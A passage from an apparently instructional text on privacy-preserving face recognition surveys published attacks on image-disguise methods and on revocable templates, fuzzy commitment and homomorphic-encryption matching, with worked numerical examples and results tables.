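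Most of the methods also have no secret key. Encryption remains secure even when an attacker knows how it works, because the attacker lacks the key. With these methods, the recogniser has to accept disguised images from every customer without knowing the random choices each phone made. An attacker can install the app, disguise thousands of public photographs, and use the pairs of original and disguised images to train a network that reverses the process. Keeping the method secret wouldn't help for long, because the software that applies it is on every customer's phone.

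## Testing whether a disguised image still reveals the person

Researchers who invent a disguise method usually attack it themselves and present a failed attack as evidence that it protects people, but an attack can also fail because it is weak. The inventors of DuetFace, one such method, failed to break it in their first attack, but a year later many of the same researchers rebuilt faces from its disguised images. Two outside teams have since tested five of the disguise methods more thoroughly and recovered recognisable faces from all five.

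Researchers have no agreed test for whether a disguised image still reveals the person. In *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) surveyed 112 methods for the related task of hiding people's identities in pictures and concluded that researchers still need standard benchmarks.

### A test in six steps

The two teams' work suggests the following procedure:

1. Let the attacker run the method. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A disguise without a key must therefore withstand an attacker who has the app, though not the random choices that Anna's phone made.
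2. Disguise public photographs and keep each original with its disguised version. Put all of a person's pictures either in the training set or in the test set. Otherwise the attacker's network may memorise certain people instead of learning to undo the disguise.
3. Train more than one kind of attack, and continue until further training no longer helps. A half-trained network produces blurred faces, which are easy to mistake for protection.
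4. Check whose face the attacker has rebuilt, using recognisers that played no part in the attack and a different photograph of the person. A portrait with the wrong pose or background differs from the original in almost every pixel but can still identify Anna.
5. Repeat the attack with fewer pairs, to find out whether restricting access to the disguise software would help.
6. Try to predict sex, age and ethnicity from the disguised image, since a provider can use these to profile customers without rebuilding a face.

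### Training a recogniser on disguised images

In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues applied this kind of test to MinusFace, PartialFace and DecoyFace. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious provider that can submit photographs to the disguise software and collect the results.

The attack uses two copies of an ArcFace recogniser. One copy, the teacher, receives the original photograph *x* and never changes. The other, the student, receives the disguised version *P*(*x*). Training adjusts the student to produce the same embedding as the teacher, a technique called distillation. If *s* is the student and *t* the teacher, the loss is

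$$L = 1 - \cos\big(s(P(x)),\; t(x)\big)$$

Suppose the teacher converts a photograph into (2, 1, 2). If the student converts the disguised version into (4, −3, 0), the cosine is 0.33 and the loss is 0.67. After more training, the student might produce (2, 2, 1), which reduces the loss to 0.11.

The student starts as a working recogniser, so it only has to adapt to a new kind of input. For MinusFace and PartialFace, the researchers replaced its first layer with one that accepts a different number of channels. In DecoyFace, the phone has already run the first part of a recogniser, so they removed the corresponding layers from the student.

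To attack Anna, the provider runs her disguised upload through the student and gives the resulting embedding to Arc2Face, which generates a portrait from it. The provider does not try to recover the original pixels.

Guo and colleagues trained on pictures of 30,000 people from MS-Celeb-1M, used another 2,000 people to decide when to stop training, and tested on 2,000 more. They took everyone from one collection because different public collections often contain the same people, and the duplicates are hard to find. They then used two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon's, to check whether each rebuilt face matched the original photograph at the strictest thresholds, which for Face++ meant one false accept in 100,000.

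For MinusFace and PartialFace, the student's embedding was typically closer to the teacher's than the embeddings of two ordinary photographs of the same person are to each other. A provider could therefore use the student's embedding to search for Anna in another company's database without generating a picture, although the researchers did not test this.

### How a weak attack made two methods look safe

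Mi and colleagues attacked MinusFace with a U-Net and reported "effective privacy protection". Guo and colleagues trained the same U-Net with a basic optimiser, got almost uniform pictures, and then made two changes.

The first change was to add instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of each picture to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so faint differences become as large as strong ones. With this change, blurred faces like those in the earlier papers appeared early in training. They became clearer as training continued, but fine details were still missing.

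The second change was to switch the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the network's weights, from SGD to AdamW. SGD multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so if two weights have gradients of 0.001 and 1, it moves the second a thousand times as far as the first. AdamW adjusts for the usual size of each weight's gradient, so both weights move by similar amounts. With both changes, the U-Net recovered the faces almost completely.

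The table shows how often the two services accepted a rebuilt face as the person in the original photograph.

| Attack | Checked by | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with SGD, no normalisation | Face++ | 0.0% | 0.8% | – |
| | Amazon | 0.0% | 6.4% | – |
| U-Net with AdamW and normalisation | Face++ | 99.8% | 100% | 1.4% |
| | Amazon | 99.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Distillation | Face++ | 98.0% | 99.4% | 81.0% |
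| | Amazon | 99.4% | 99.6% | 74.9% |

Both changes used techniques that were already years old when MinusFace and PartialFace were first tested, so a real attacker would probably have tried them.

The improved U-Net can be worse for Anna than distillation because it recovers something close to the selfie she sent, including her expression. On PartialFace, the U-Net's pictures had an average similarity of 0.94 to the originals, measured with AdaFace, another recogniser. The new portraits from distillation scored 0.70.

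### Why the decoy failed

DecoyFace defeated even the improved U-Net, which rebuilt the decoy's face, as Ren and colleagues intended. But the student learns to extract the identity information that the server needs to recognise Anna.

Ren and colleagues had tested DecoyFace with two different generators, but they used both to try to rebuild the picture. Their own threat model includes a curious server and an attacker who can submit pictures to the phone's software and collect the output, so they can't easily object that distillation assumes too powerful an attacker.

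A better objection is that Guo and colleagues attacked a copy of DecoyFace. It has no public code, so they recreated it from the paper with an automated replication tool. Under the U-Net attack, their copy revealed the right person in 2.61% of cases, compared with 2.93% in the original paper. The close match is reassuring because a small change to DecoyFace's settings can raise this figure sharply. However, the published comparison covers only measures of protection, so it doesn't show whether the copy recognises people as accurately as the original. A copy that retained more identity information would be easier to attack by distillation.

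The attack also worked less well on unfamiliar pictures. In a test on 200 computer-generated faces, Amazon accepted all of the faces that distillation rebuilt from PartialFace and 98.5% of those from MinusFace, but only 41.5% of those from DecoyFace. Face++ accepted 66.0% of the faces rebuilt from DecoyFace.

### Matching a different photograph

A rebuilt face might match the original photograph partly because it copies that picture's lighting or pose. A stalker or a second company would have other pictures of Anna, so Guo and colleagues also compared each rebuilt face with a different photograph of the same person. Amazon accepted these shares:

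| Attack | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved U-Net | 96.2% | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| Distillation | 78.4% | 89.0% | 41.9% |

For comparison, Amazon accepted 92.6% of the portraits that Arc2Face generated from the embeddings of undisguised photographs. PartialFace therefore lowered the distillation attack's acceptance rate by less than four percentage points. The U-Net's acceptance rate was higher than 92.6% because it restores the photograph directly, which avoids the errors Arc2Face makes when generating a new one. The students for MinusFace and PartialFace trained longer than in the main test, so their results in the two tables aren't strictly comparable.

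DecoyFace more than halved the success rate, an improvement over the other two methods. But a bank could hardly tell its customers that their faces were hidden from a provider that could produce a matching portrait of two in five of them.

### Why picture quality is a poor measure of privacy

Dai and colleagues compared FracFace with earlier methods using a protection score. PartialFace scored 68%, MinusFace 85% and FracFace 100%. They judged rebuilt pictures mainly by how much their pixels, structure and texture differed from the originals. A well-trained U-Net recovers nearly every face from PartialFace and MinusFace, so those two methods' scores are a poor measure of the risk to a customer.

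FracFace's score remains in doubt. Guo and colleagues left the method out because its code didn't match the paper, and neither that code nor their own implementation reproduced the published results. Ren and colleagues' reimplementation also fell short of the reported accuracy.

*GAN-Invert* (Kashyap and Ali, 2026) provides further evidence against pixel measures. It attacks ten methods for altering face pictures, including one whose description fits MinusFace. A U-Net rebuilds the face, while a second network learns to tell rebuilt pictures from real photographs, which pushes the U-Net to produce realistic faces. Training also penalises the U-Net when the rebuilt face has the wrong identity, age or sex.

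On a collection of celebrity portraits, the pictures rebuilt from the MinusFace-like method scored the worst of the ten methods on all three measures of picture quality. Yet their average similarity to the originals, as measured by ArcFace, was 0.87. Pictures rebuilt from four of the other methods looked better but were less similar to the originals. A test based on picture quality would have ranked the MinusFace-like method as the safest of the ten.

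These attacks are cheap. Kashyap and Ali trained each one in about 5.2 hours on a single graphics processor, and they report that a faster processor rents for about $2.30 an hour. At that price, training an attack on a method costs about $12. Each face then takes 17 milliseconds.

They also claim to prove that if a method changes a picture only to a limited extent, a neural network can reverse it with as small an error as the attacker likes. The proof has a gap, because a method could turn two slightly different photographs into the same disguised image, and no network could then determine which photograph it came from. Their experiments are more convincing, but they can't rule out that a better disguise exists.

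### Attacking with few pairs

A company might try to prevent these attacks by limiting how many pictures anyone can disguise. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on two photographs each of between 256 and 8,192 people. The student could already recognise faces, so they made the comparison fair by first training the U-Net to reproduce ordinary portraits.

Both attacks succeeded fairly often against PartialFace, even with photographs of only a few people. Against MinusFace, distillation succeeded far more often than the U-Net until both approached their maximum at around 2,048 people (4,096 photographs). Producing one MinusFace image takes 69 milliseconds on a laptop, so an attacker could disguise all 4,096 photographs in under five minutes.

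A limit would help only if it were much lower than this and applied to software running on customers' own phones. It still would not restrain a provider that wrote the software.

### Sex, race and age

Guo and colleagues added a small network for predicting personal attributes to the trained student model, and trained the combination on FairFace, a collection of photographs labeled by sex, age and seven racial groups. The combined model made its predictions directly from the disguised images, without rebuilding any faces. The last row shows the same test on undisguised photographs.

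| Input | Sex | Race | Age group | Average error in age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 5.3 years |
| PartialFace | 93.5% | 68.6% | 56.6% | 4.9 years |
| DecoyFace | 89.4% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 5.7 years |
| Undisguised photographs | 94.3% | 71.3% | 60.3% | 4.4 years |

The disguises removed little of this information. Even with DecoyFace, a provider could guess a customer's sex correctly about nine times in ten and estimate their age with an error only 1.3 years larger than from the original photograph. DecoyFace protects Anna less here than in the portrait test because the provider can sort her into a group without knowing what she looks like.

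### Rebuilding a face from scores alone

The attacks described so far require the disguised image, which a provider receives but an outsider may not. *Validating Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition under a Minimum Assumption* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tests DuetFace, PartialFace and the method of Ji and colleagues against a dishonest client who poses as an ordinary user and knows only the similarity scores the service returns.

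Their attack, Map2V, searches for Anna's face with StyleGAN2, a generator that converts lists of numbers into realistic portraits:

1. The attacker generates 500 different faces, submits each through the service's own disguise, and records how similar each one is to Anna's enrolled face.
2. The attacker averages the lists of numbers behind the five highest-scoring faces and uses the result as a starting point.
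3. In each of 400 rounds, the attacker makes 16 small random changes to the list and submits the resulting faces. The changes in score indicate which direction to move in.

This takes 500 + 400 × 16 = 6,900 queries for each person, about a sixth of the number in the eigenface attack on ArcFace. Averaging the five best faces at the start reduces the risk of overfitting to one recogniser. In a test on DuetFace, averaging barely changed how well DuetFace recognised the rebuilt faces, but it raised other systems' score from 79.8% to 84.6%.

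The table compares the results for 200 people from LFW with those of an earlier attack by Mi and colleagues, which used about a million queries to train a U-Net. Each figure is a recogniser's accuracy on the rebuilt faces. In the last three columns, Zhang and colleagues compared the rebuilt faces either with the photograph under attack or with other photographs of the same person.

| Method | U-Net attack by Mi and colleagues | Map2V, same photograph | Map2V, other photographs | Map2V, other photographs, checked by ArcFace |
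|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuetFace | 96.5% | 97.5% | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| Ji and colleagues | 79.6% | 96.4% | 88.3% | 73.5% |
| PartialFace | 65.4% | 98.9% | 93.4% | 67.5% |

PartialFace looked safest in the earlier test but did worst in this one when its own recogniser checked the faces. The earlier attacker had far more access but learned less because its network was poorly trained, so giving an attacker generous access doesn't by itself make a test strict.

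The 67.5% in the last column is only a modest success for the attack if half of the comparisons involve different people, as in the usual LFW test, because guessing would then score 50%. Many of the faces seem to be better at passing the attacked system's check than at resembling the person.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 people to identify 30 of the rebuilt faces. For each face, participants chose between a photograph of the real person, photographs of three others of the same race, sex and age group, and "none". They chose the right person 94% of the time overall and 84% of the time for the hardest face. This is some of the best evidence that people can recognise a face rebuilt from a protected system, although choosing from four photographs is easier than recognising a stranger in the street.

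On celebrity portraits, an automatic attribute classifier assigned the rebuilt face and the original to the same sex only about 48% of the time, even though the systems under attack recognised the rebuilt faces with 97–98% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor-quality originals, which may have confused the classifier. The systems may also have recognised some faces that did not look like the person, so a thorough test should include human judges as well as software.

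Map2V suits an attacker who wants one particular face, because it needs thousands of scores for each person and, as Han and colleagues note, takes a long time to run. The limits on scores and failed attempts that stop the eigenface attack would also block Map2V. Distillation needs no scores from the service, and once the provider has trained the student, the provider can run it on every disguised image in its records.

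### Disguises meant to fool machines

Some people want the opposite protection, so that friends can recognise them in the pictures they post but face search engines can't. Guo and colleagues also attacked four methods designed for this, using only 2,048 training photographs of 1,024 people.

The student trained on pairs of photographs of each person, so that it would match the person and not just the picture. The test involved searching for 192 people in a gallery of 107,676 pictures, with either the search picture or its match protected. Before the attack, an ordinary recogniser ranked the right picture first in 0.5–3.6% of searches, depending on the protection method; after it, the student did so in 48.4–89.6%.

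These methods are designed to keep a person's appearance and remove the information machines use, while MinusFace and the others are designed to do the reverse. Both approaches failed against a recogniser trained on their output, which suggests that people and machines rely on much of the same information. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the two kinds of information can never be separated.

### Testing methods that use a key

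None of the disguises that Guo and colleagues tested uses a secret key. The researchers suggest either adding a key that the provider doesn't have, as in some revocable templates, or computing on encrypted data.

But a key helps only if the attack fails without it. Two of the methods that Kashyap and Ali attacked, RiDDLE and Identity Transformers, replace a person's face with someone else's and restore it when given the right password. Kashyap and Ali disguised public photographs with their own passwords and trained a network on the pairs of original and disguised images. They then used the network to rebuild other people's faces from pictures protected with passwords the attackers didn't know. In a gallery of 1,000 people, ArcFace matched 80% of the faces rebuilt from RiDDLE and 91.9% of those from Identity Transformers to a different photograph of the right person.

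The disguised images evidently kept traces of the original face that a network could learn to use regardless of the password. Tests of a keyed method should therefore let the attacker train with many other keys before trying to recover a face protected with an unknown key.

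## Storing templates that can be revoked

Disguising a picture before upload doesn't protect the template that the bank stores, and a thief who copies the database gets every customer's template. Template protection changes what the bank stores so that a stolen template is useless and the bank can replace it.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets three requirements for a stored template. Nobody should be able to recover the embedding or the face from it (irreversibility). The bank should be able to cancel it and make another from the same face (renewability), which *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) compares to resetting a password. And someone who holds two databases should not be able to tell which templates in them belong to the same person (unlinkability). Researchers call renewable templates revocable, or cancelable.

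### Rotating an embedding with a secret matrix

A simple way to make a template revocable is to rotate the embedding. The software multiplies it by a secret matrix at enrolment and again at every login. Suppose the matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (*a*, *b*, *c*) into (−*b*, −*c*, *a*). Anna's embedding (2, 1, 2) becomes (−1, −2, 2), and the bank stores that. Her login selfie (2, 2, 1) becomes (−2, −1, 2). Multiplying the two position by position gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and both still have length 3, so the similarity is 0.89, the same as without the rotation. This works for any two embeddings *x* and *y*, because a rotation matrix multiplied by its own transpose gives the identity matrix *I*:

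$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry) = x^\top R^\top R\, y = x^\top I\, y = x \cdot y$$

Recognition is therefore exactly as accurate as before. If the database leaks, the bank picks a new matrix, such as one that turns (*a*, *b*, *c*) into (*c*, −*a*, −*b*), and stores (2, −2, −1). The old and new templates have a similarity of 0, so the stolen one no longer matches the one on file.

All of this depends on the matrix staying secret. A thief who has it can reverse the rotation, turn (−1, −2, 2) back into (2, 1, 2), and generate a picture of Anna's face from the result.

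If the bank uses one matrix for all its customers, the thief may be able to work it out without stealing it. A rotated gallery looks like the output of a different recogniser, and attackers can translate between recognisers by fitting a matrix to a few hundred matching pairs. Most revocable methods therefore give each person their own key, a short random number that the software uses to generate their matrix. The key might be on Anna's phone, on a card or on a separate server. Personal keys suit logins better than searches, because searching a million templates means transforming the probe with each of a million keys.

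### Measuring unlinkability

The usual measure of linkability runs from 0, when a thief learns nothing by comparing templates, to 1, when the thief can always tell. Researchers make several templates of each person with different keys and compare them all. They then sort the similarity scores into those from the same person and those from different people. If *r*(*s*) is how many times likelier a score *s* is for the same person than for different people, the linkability of that score is

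$$D(s) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(s) - 1}{r(s) + 1}\right)$$

for an attacker who starts out thinking both cases equally likely. The system's linkability is the average of *D*(*s*) over the pairs that really do belong to the same person. In this invented example, it is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

| Score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | *r*(*s*) | *D*(*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.5 |
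| Middle | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 |

The measure is valid only if the thief compares the templates as they are. Rotated templates would do very well on it, but a thief with both matrices could undo the rotations and compare the original embeddings. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel warn in their survey that attackers may find ways to link templates without using comparison scores.

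### The stolen-key test

ISO/IEC 30136, a related standard for testing template protection, describes a worst case called full disclosure, in which the attacker knows the method and all its keys. In a 2021 survey of 46 papers on protecting templates in neural-network face recognition, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel found that researchers rarely tested their methods under full disclosure. Only two lines of work had tried to invert protected templates, and one of those was Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel's own. Most of the others argued from theory, often assuming that the keys would stay secret or that an attacker could only guess at random. Fewer than a quarter measured unlinkability by experiment, and many simply stated that a new key would give an unlinkable template.

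Testing has improved since then. Researchers have attacked several methods using the keys. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, a 2025 paper on aid agencies' databases, measured accuracy, irreversibility and unlinkability together. Some methods have proved much weaker than they appeared in their first tests.

### BioHashing

BioHashing multiplies the embedding by a person's secret matrix and then reduces each resulting number to one bit, 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 if not. With a threshold of zero, Anna's rotated template (−1, −2, 2) becomes 001, and so does her rotated selfie (−2, −1, 2). The system counts how many bits differ, so it can tolerate a few mismatches. A thief who has the matrix can no longer undo the transformation exactly, because the bits don't record the sizes of the numbers.

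In *MLP-Hash*, Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2022) tested BioHashing with three face recognisers. To simulate theft, they gave every impostor the key of the person they were impersonating. The table shows the share of pairs of photos of the same person that were accepted on LFW, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one impostor pair in 1,000.

| Recogniser | No protection | Key secret | Key stolen |
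|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.73% | 98.84% | 98.56% |
| FaceNet | 93.17% | 96.81% | 83.19% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 93.33% | 99.95% | 64.13% |

Protection seems to improve recognition when keys are secret, because an impostor has the wrong key as well as the wrong face, and the wrong key scrambles even a lookalike's embedding. The last column is a fairer test of how well the bits still represent the face. ArcFace loses almost nothing there, while the weakest recogniser misses more than a third of true pairs.

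Anna's own scores don't depend on whether somebody else has her key, so the drop in the last column must come from the stricter threshold the researchers needed to keep false accepts at one in 1,000. A real bank that had set its threshold while the keys were secret would go on accepting its customers but also accept more impostors with stolen keys.

The researchers also tried to invert the templates with the keys known, using a numerical solver, which adjusts a guess until it produces the stolen template. With ArcFace embeddings of people filmed on phones and laptops, an unprotected system accepted 10.5% of the recovered embeddings when set to allow one false accept in 1,000, and 43.8% when set to allow one in 100. Their own method, MLP-Hash, passes the embedding through a random neural network before rounding it to bits. Its rates were only slightly lower, at 9.1% and 39.1%.

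### PolyProtect

PolyProtect replaces the matrix with polynomials. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021), in *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios*, wanted templates that would be hard to invert even for someone who knew the key. Their method takes five numbers from the embedding at a time and combines them into one:

$$p_1 = c_1 v_1^{e_1} + c_2 v_2^{e_2} + c_3 v_3^{e_3} + c_4 v_4^{e_4} + c_5 v_5^{e_5}$$

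The key consists of the coefficients *c*, whole numbers from −50 to 50, and the exponents *e*, the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. A smaller version could have three terms, with coefficients 3, −1 and 2 and exponents 1, 3 and 2. Anna's embedding (2, 1, 2) then gives 3 × 2 − 1³ + 2 × 2² = 13. But (1, 2, 3) also gives 3 × 1 − 2³ + 2 × 3² = 13, so a thief who knows the key still can't tell from 13 which embedding was hers.

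Neighbouring groups of five numbers can overlap. With no overlap, a 512-number embedding becomes a template of 103 numbers, and with an overlap of three it becomes one of 255. More overlap preserves more information about the face, which helps recognition but also helps anyone who steals the template.

The 2021 tests used 128-number FaceNet embeddings and a threshold of one false accept in 1,000. With secret keys and an overlap of two, PolyProtect accepted 99.59% of true pairs, compared with 99.62% without protection. With stolen keys and an overlap of three, it accepted about 98%. A solver given the keys inverted at most 1% of templates with overlaps of up to two, and 15% with an overlap of three.

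PolyProtect's average linkability was also low, between 0.09 and 0.16, but some pairs of templates were easy to link. When two templates were almost identical or pointed in almost opposite directions, they nearly always belonged to the same person. A thief with two large databases could search them for such pairs.

Replacing templates creates another risk, because every template made from the same embedding gives the thief more equations for the same unknowns. Four or five templates were enough to invert most of them when the overlap was three. The researchers used one embedding for all the templates, which favours the attacker, since a bank would normally ask Anna for a new selfie each time.

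*A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026), from the same laboratory that developed the method, describes an attack that inverted most templates. The 2021 solver looked for an embedding whose protected version had the same length and direction as the stolen template. The new attack matches only the direction, which is all that cosine similarity checks. To choose better keys, the paper proposes picking one at random, attacking the template it produces, and trying another if the attack succeeds. The table shows results for 512-number embeddings of 337 people photographed in a studio, at a false accept rate of one in 1,000.

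| Overlap | Inverted, random key | Inverted, selected key | True pairs missed, random key | True pairs missed, selected key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 95.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The attack had some unrealistic help, because its starting guesses came from the statistics of the embeddings it was trying to recover. Even so, nobody should use PolyProtect with random keys. Selected keys resist the solver, but with an overlap of three, finding one took about 30 minutes and 442 failed attempts per person. The share of missed true pairs also rose from 1.1% to 5.8% on infrared pictures of drivers.

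The selection process checks a key only against this solver, not against other attacks. In 2024, before key selection existed, Zhong and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate faces from PolyProtect templates. At a false accept rate of one in 1,000, a recogniser accepted 73.8% of these faces, compared with 27.6% for MLP-Hash. It remains to be seen how well selected keys resist a trained generator.

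Personal keys also make it hard for aid agencies to find people who have enrolled twice to claim more than their share. One person enrolled with two keys looks like two people, as unlinkability requires. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, therefore tested giving everyone the same key. They report that their selection method can find shared keys that protect all the templates against the solver, even when it chooses the keys using random vectors instead of faces. But an attacker who learned the shared key could use it to transform millions of public faces, then train a generator on the pairs of faces and templates.

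### SlerpFace

SlerpFace, the method of Zhong and colleagues, aims to stop diffusion models in particular. These models generate inconsistent faces from random noise, so SlerpFace moves each template most of the way towards noise. If *t* is the template, *k* a random key vector and θ the angle between them, the protected template is

$$p = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, t + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, k$$

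With α set to 0.9, the template turns nine tenths of the way towards the key. The differences between templates all shrink, but templates of the same person stay closer together than templates of different people.

Someone who knows the key can solve this equation for *t*. To prevent that, SlerpFace divides the template into 49 groups of 16 numbers, rotates each group separately and then sets about half of the numbers to zero. On IJB-C, it accepted 92.25% of true pairs at a false accept rate of one in 10,000, compared with 95.52% without protection and 89.96% for PolyProtect. Its linkability was 0.05. The diffusion attack succeeded against 98.8% of unprotected templates and 0.1% of SlerpFace's.

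SlerpFace's resistance to an attacker who has the key is less certain, and this matters because its server gives both templates and keys to the devices that do the matching. Zhong and colleagues found that a solver needed 3.6 attempts on average to recover one group. They raised 3.6 to the power of 49 to get about 10²⁷ attempts for the whole template, and concluded that recovery was infeasible. That conclusion assumes that the attacker has to solve all 49 groups in the same attempt. An attacker who could recognise a good solution for one group could keep it and move on to the next, and would need only about 176 attempts (49 × 3.6).

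The attacker may not need the zeroed numbers either. An attacker with the key lacks only the angle θ in each group, and guessing it reveals the half of the numbers that weren't zeroed. The attack by Han and colleagues sometimes succeeded with less than half of an ordinary embedding.

### Fuzzy commitment, step by step

Fuzzy commitment needs no secret key. It masks a random codeword with the face template and stores the result along with a hash of the codeword. An error-correcting code corrects for the differences between two photographs of the same face. The simplest such code repeats every bit three times and corrects errors by majority vote, so its codewords for two secret bits are 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111.

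1. At enrolment, the software turns Anna's embedding into bits, say 101101.
2. It picks a random codeword, 111000.
3. It compares the two position by position, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The bank stores this difference, 010101.
4. The bank also stores a hash of 111000, and deletes the face bits and the codeword.
5. At login, a new photograph gives 100101, with one bit wrong. Comparing this with the stored difference in the same way gives 110000.
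6. Majority vote corrects 110 to 111 and leaves 000 alone, which gives 111000. Its hash matches the stored one, so Anna gets in.

A stranger whose face gives 011010 would get 001111, which majority vote corrects to 000111. The hash of that codeword doesn't match.

A fuzzy extractor also produces a secret key from the face. After recovering 111000, the software can combine it with the stored difference to get the exact enrolment bits, 101101. It then hashes these bits with a public random number, which gives the same key at every login. Anna could use this key to encrypt her files. The key looks random to anyone who sees only the stored data, as long as the face bits were unpredictable enough.

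But the stored difference reveals part of the face. The first three bits of any codeword are equal, so the 010 at the start of the difference means that Anna's first three bits are either 101 or 010. Her last three bits also have only two possible values, for the same reason. A thief therefore has four possibilities to check against the hash instead of 64. In general, a code of this type that turns *k* secret bits into *n* bits can reveal up to *n* − *k* bits about the face. Photographs of the same person vary a lot, so the code has to correct many errors, which keeps *k* small.

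Fuzzy commitment can also fail the unlinkability requirement. Suppose Anna enrols elsewhere with the codeword 000111, and the second service stores 101010. When a thief compares the two stored differences, her face bits cancel out and leave 111111, which is a codeword. With a longer code, two strangers' records would rarely produce anything close to a codeword, so the thief could pick out records that belong to the same person.

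### Why the face limits security

Suppose a thief has stolen Anna's fuzzy commitment record and tries other people's faces on it. As in a search of a gallery, the chance of at least one false match in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the false accept rate. Setting this to one half gives the number of guesses the thief should expect to need:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-f)}$$

At one false accept in a million, this is about 693,000 guesses. Security engineers measure this effort in bits. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a million possibilities is about 20 bits. An ordinary encryption key usually has at least 128 bits. Making the derived key longer doesn't help, because the thief guesses the face and lets the software compute the key. A bank that barely met NIST's limit of one false accept in 10,000 would get about 13 bits, or about 7,000 guesses.

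Computing 693,000 ArcFace embeddings at 15.4 milliseconds each takes about three hours, and the thief can reuse them on every other record in the database. The bank could choose a hash that takes one second to compute, so attacking one record would take about eight days. Locking the account after a few failed attempts would not help, because the thief is working on a copy.

These estimates assume randomly chosen faces, and a thief who knows something about the victim can succeed with fewer guesses. Grother found that one algorithm had a false match rate of one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. At that rate, a thief using pictures of women in this group to attack the record of another would need about 50 guesses.

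A successful guess can let an attacker reconstruct the enrolled person's face as well as gain access. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel describe an attack on fuzzy commitment that used a collection of face pictures to guess the person's bits. The attackers then trained networks to turn those bits back into an embedding and the embedding into a picture of the face.

The limit applies whenever a thief has everything needed to run a face check. It applies to BioHashing, PolyProtect and SlerpFace once the keys are stolen, even if nobody can invert the templates. While Anna's key stays on her phone, a thief who has only the bank's database can't test guesses. A thief who has only a database of encrypted templates can't test guesses either. *IDFace* (2025) argues that encrypted templates meet all three requirements as long as a separate server keeps the decryption key secret.

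## Matching encrypted embeddings

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a provider can compare templates without decrypting them. Anna's phone computes the embedding of her selfie, encrypts its 512 numbers and uploads them. The provider compares them with her encrypted template and gets an encrypted score, but cannot read the embedding, the template or the score. If the phone encrypted the image instead, the provider would also have to run the neural network on encrypted data, which takes far more computation.

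### Adding numbers without reading them

A toy version of the encryption needs only a private key, say 7, and arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000. To encrypt the number 2, the software picks a random number, 123, and a small error, 1. It computes 123 × 7 + 1 + 2 × 100 = 1,062, which wraps to 62. The ciphertext is the pair (123, 62). To decrypt it, the key holder subtracts 123 × 7 from 62, which gives 201 after wrapping. They then round to the nearest hundred, 200, and divide by 100 to recover the 2.

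Encrypting 3 with the random number 456 and the error −2 gives (456, 490). A provider without the key can add this pair to the pair for 2, position by position, and get (579, 552) without learning either number. The key holder subtracts 579 × 7 from 552, gets 499, and rounds it to 5, the sum of 2 and 3.

The errors also add up, here to −1. Multiplying two ciphertexts makes the error grow much faster. Once the error reaches 50, the result rounds to the wrong number, so a system can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row.

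Real systems also have a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but not to decrypt. They replace each number in the pair with a polynomial that has thousands of coefficients. The number of coefficients is called the ring degree. A ciphertext can then hold thousands of numbers, each in its own slot, and one addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once.

### One encrypted comparison

*Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Boddeti, 2018) uses slots to compare two faces. The provider can't take a number out of its slot, but it can rotate the whole row. The table below shows the steps for Anna's template (2, 1, 2) and selfie (2, 2, 1), each padded with a zero. It shows the numbers inside the ciphertexts, though the provider handles only the ciphertexts.

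| Step | Contents of the slots |
|---|---|
| Multiply the template and the selfie | 4, 2, 2, 0 |
| Rotate by two places | 2, 0, 4, 2 |
| Add the last two rows | 6, 2, 6, 2 |
| Rotate the sum by one place | 2, 6, 2, 6 |
| Add the last two rows | 8, 8, 8, 8 |

Every slot now holds 8, the sum used to compute cosine similarity. An embedding of 512 numbers takes nine rotations. Homomorphic encryption has no division, so the phone scales each embedding to length 1 before encrypting it. The sum then equals the cosine similarity.

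With each number in its own ciphertext, a template took up 16.5 MB and a comparison took 0.6 seconds. Packing shrank the template to 16 KB and cut the comparison to 2.45 milliseconds, including encryption and decryption. That is still about 700 times as long as comparing unencrypted embeddings. The encryption works on whole numbers, so Boddeti had to round the embeddings, but accuracy barely changed. At a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, rounding to steps of 0.0025 left the share of true pairs found on LFW at 96.74%, while steps of 0.1 lowered it to 94.72%.

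### Why a yes or no costs more than a score

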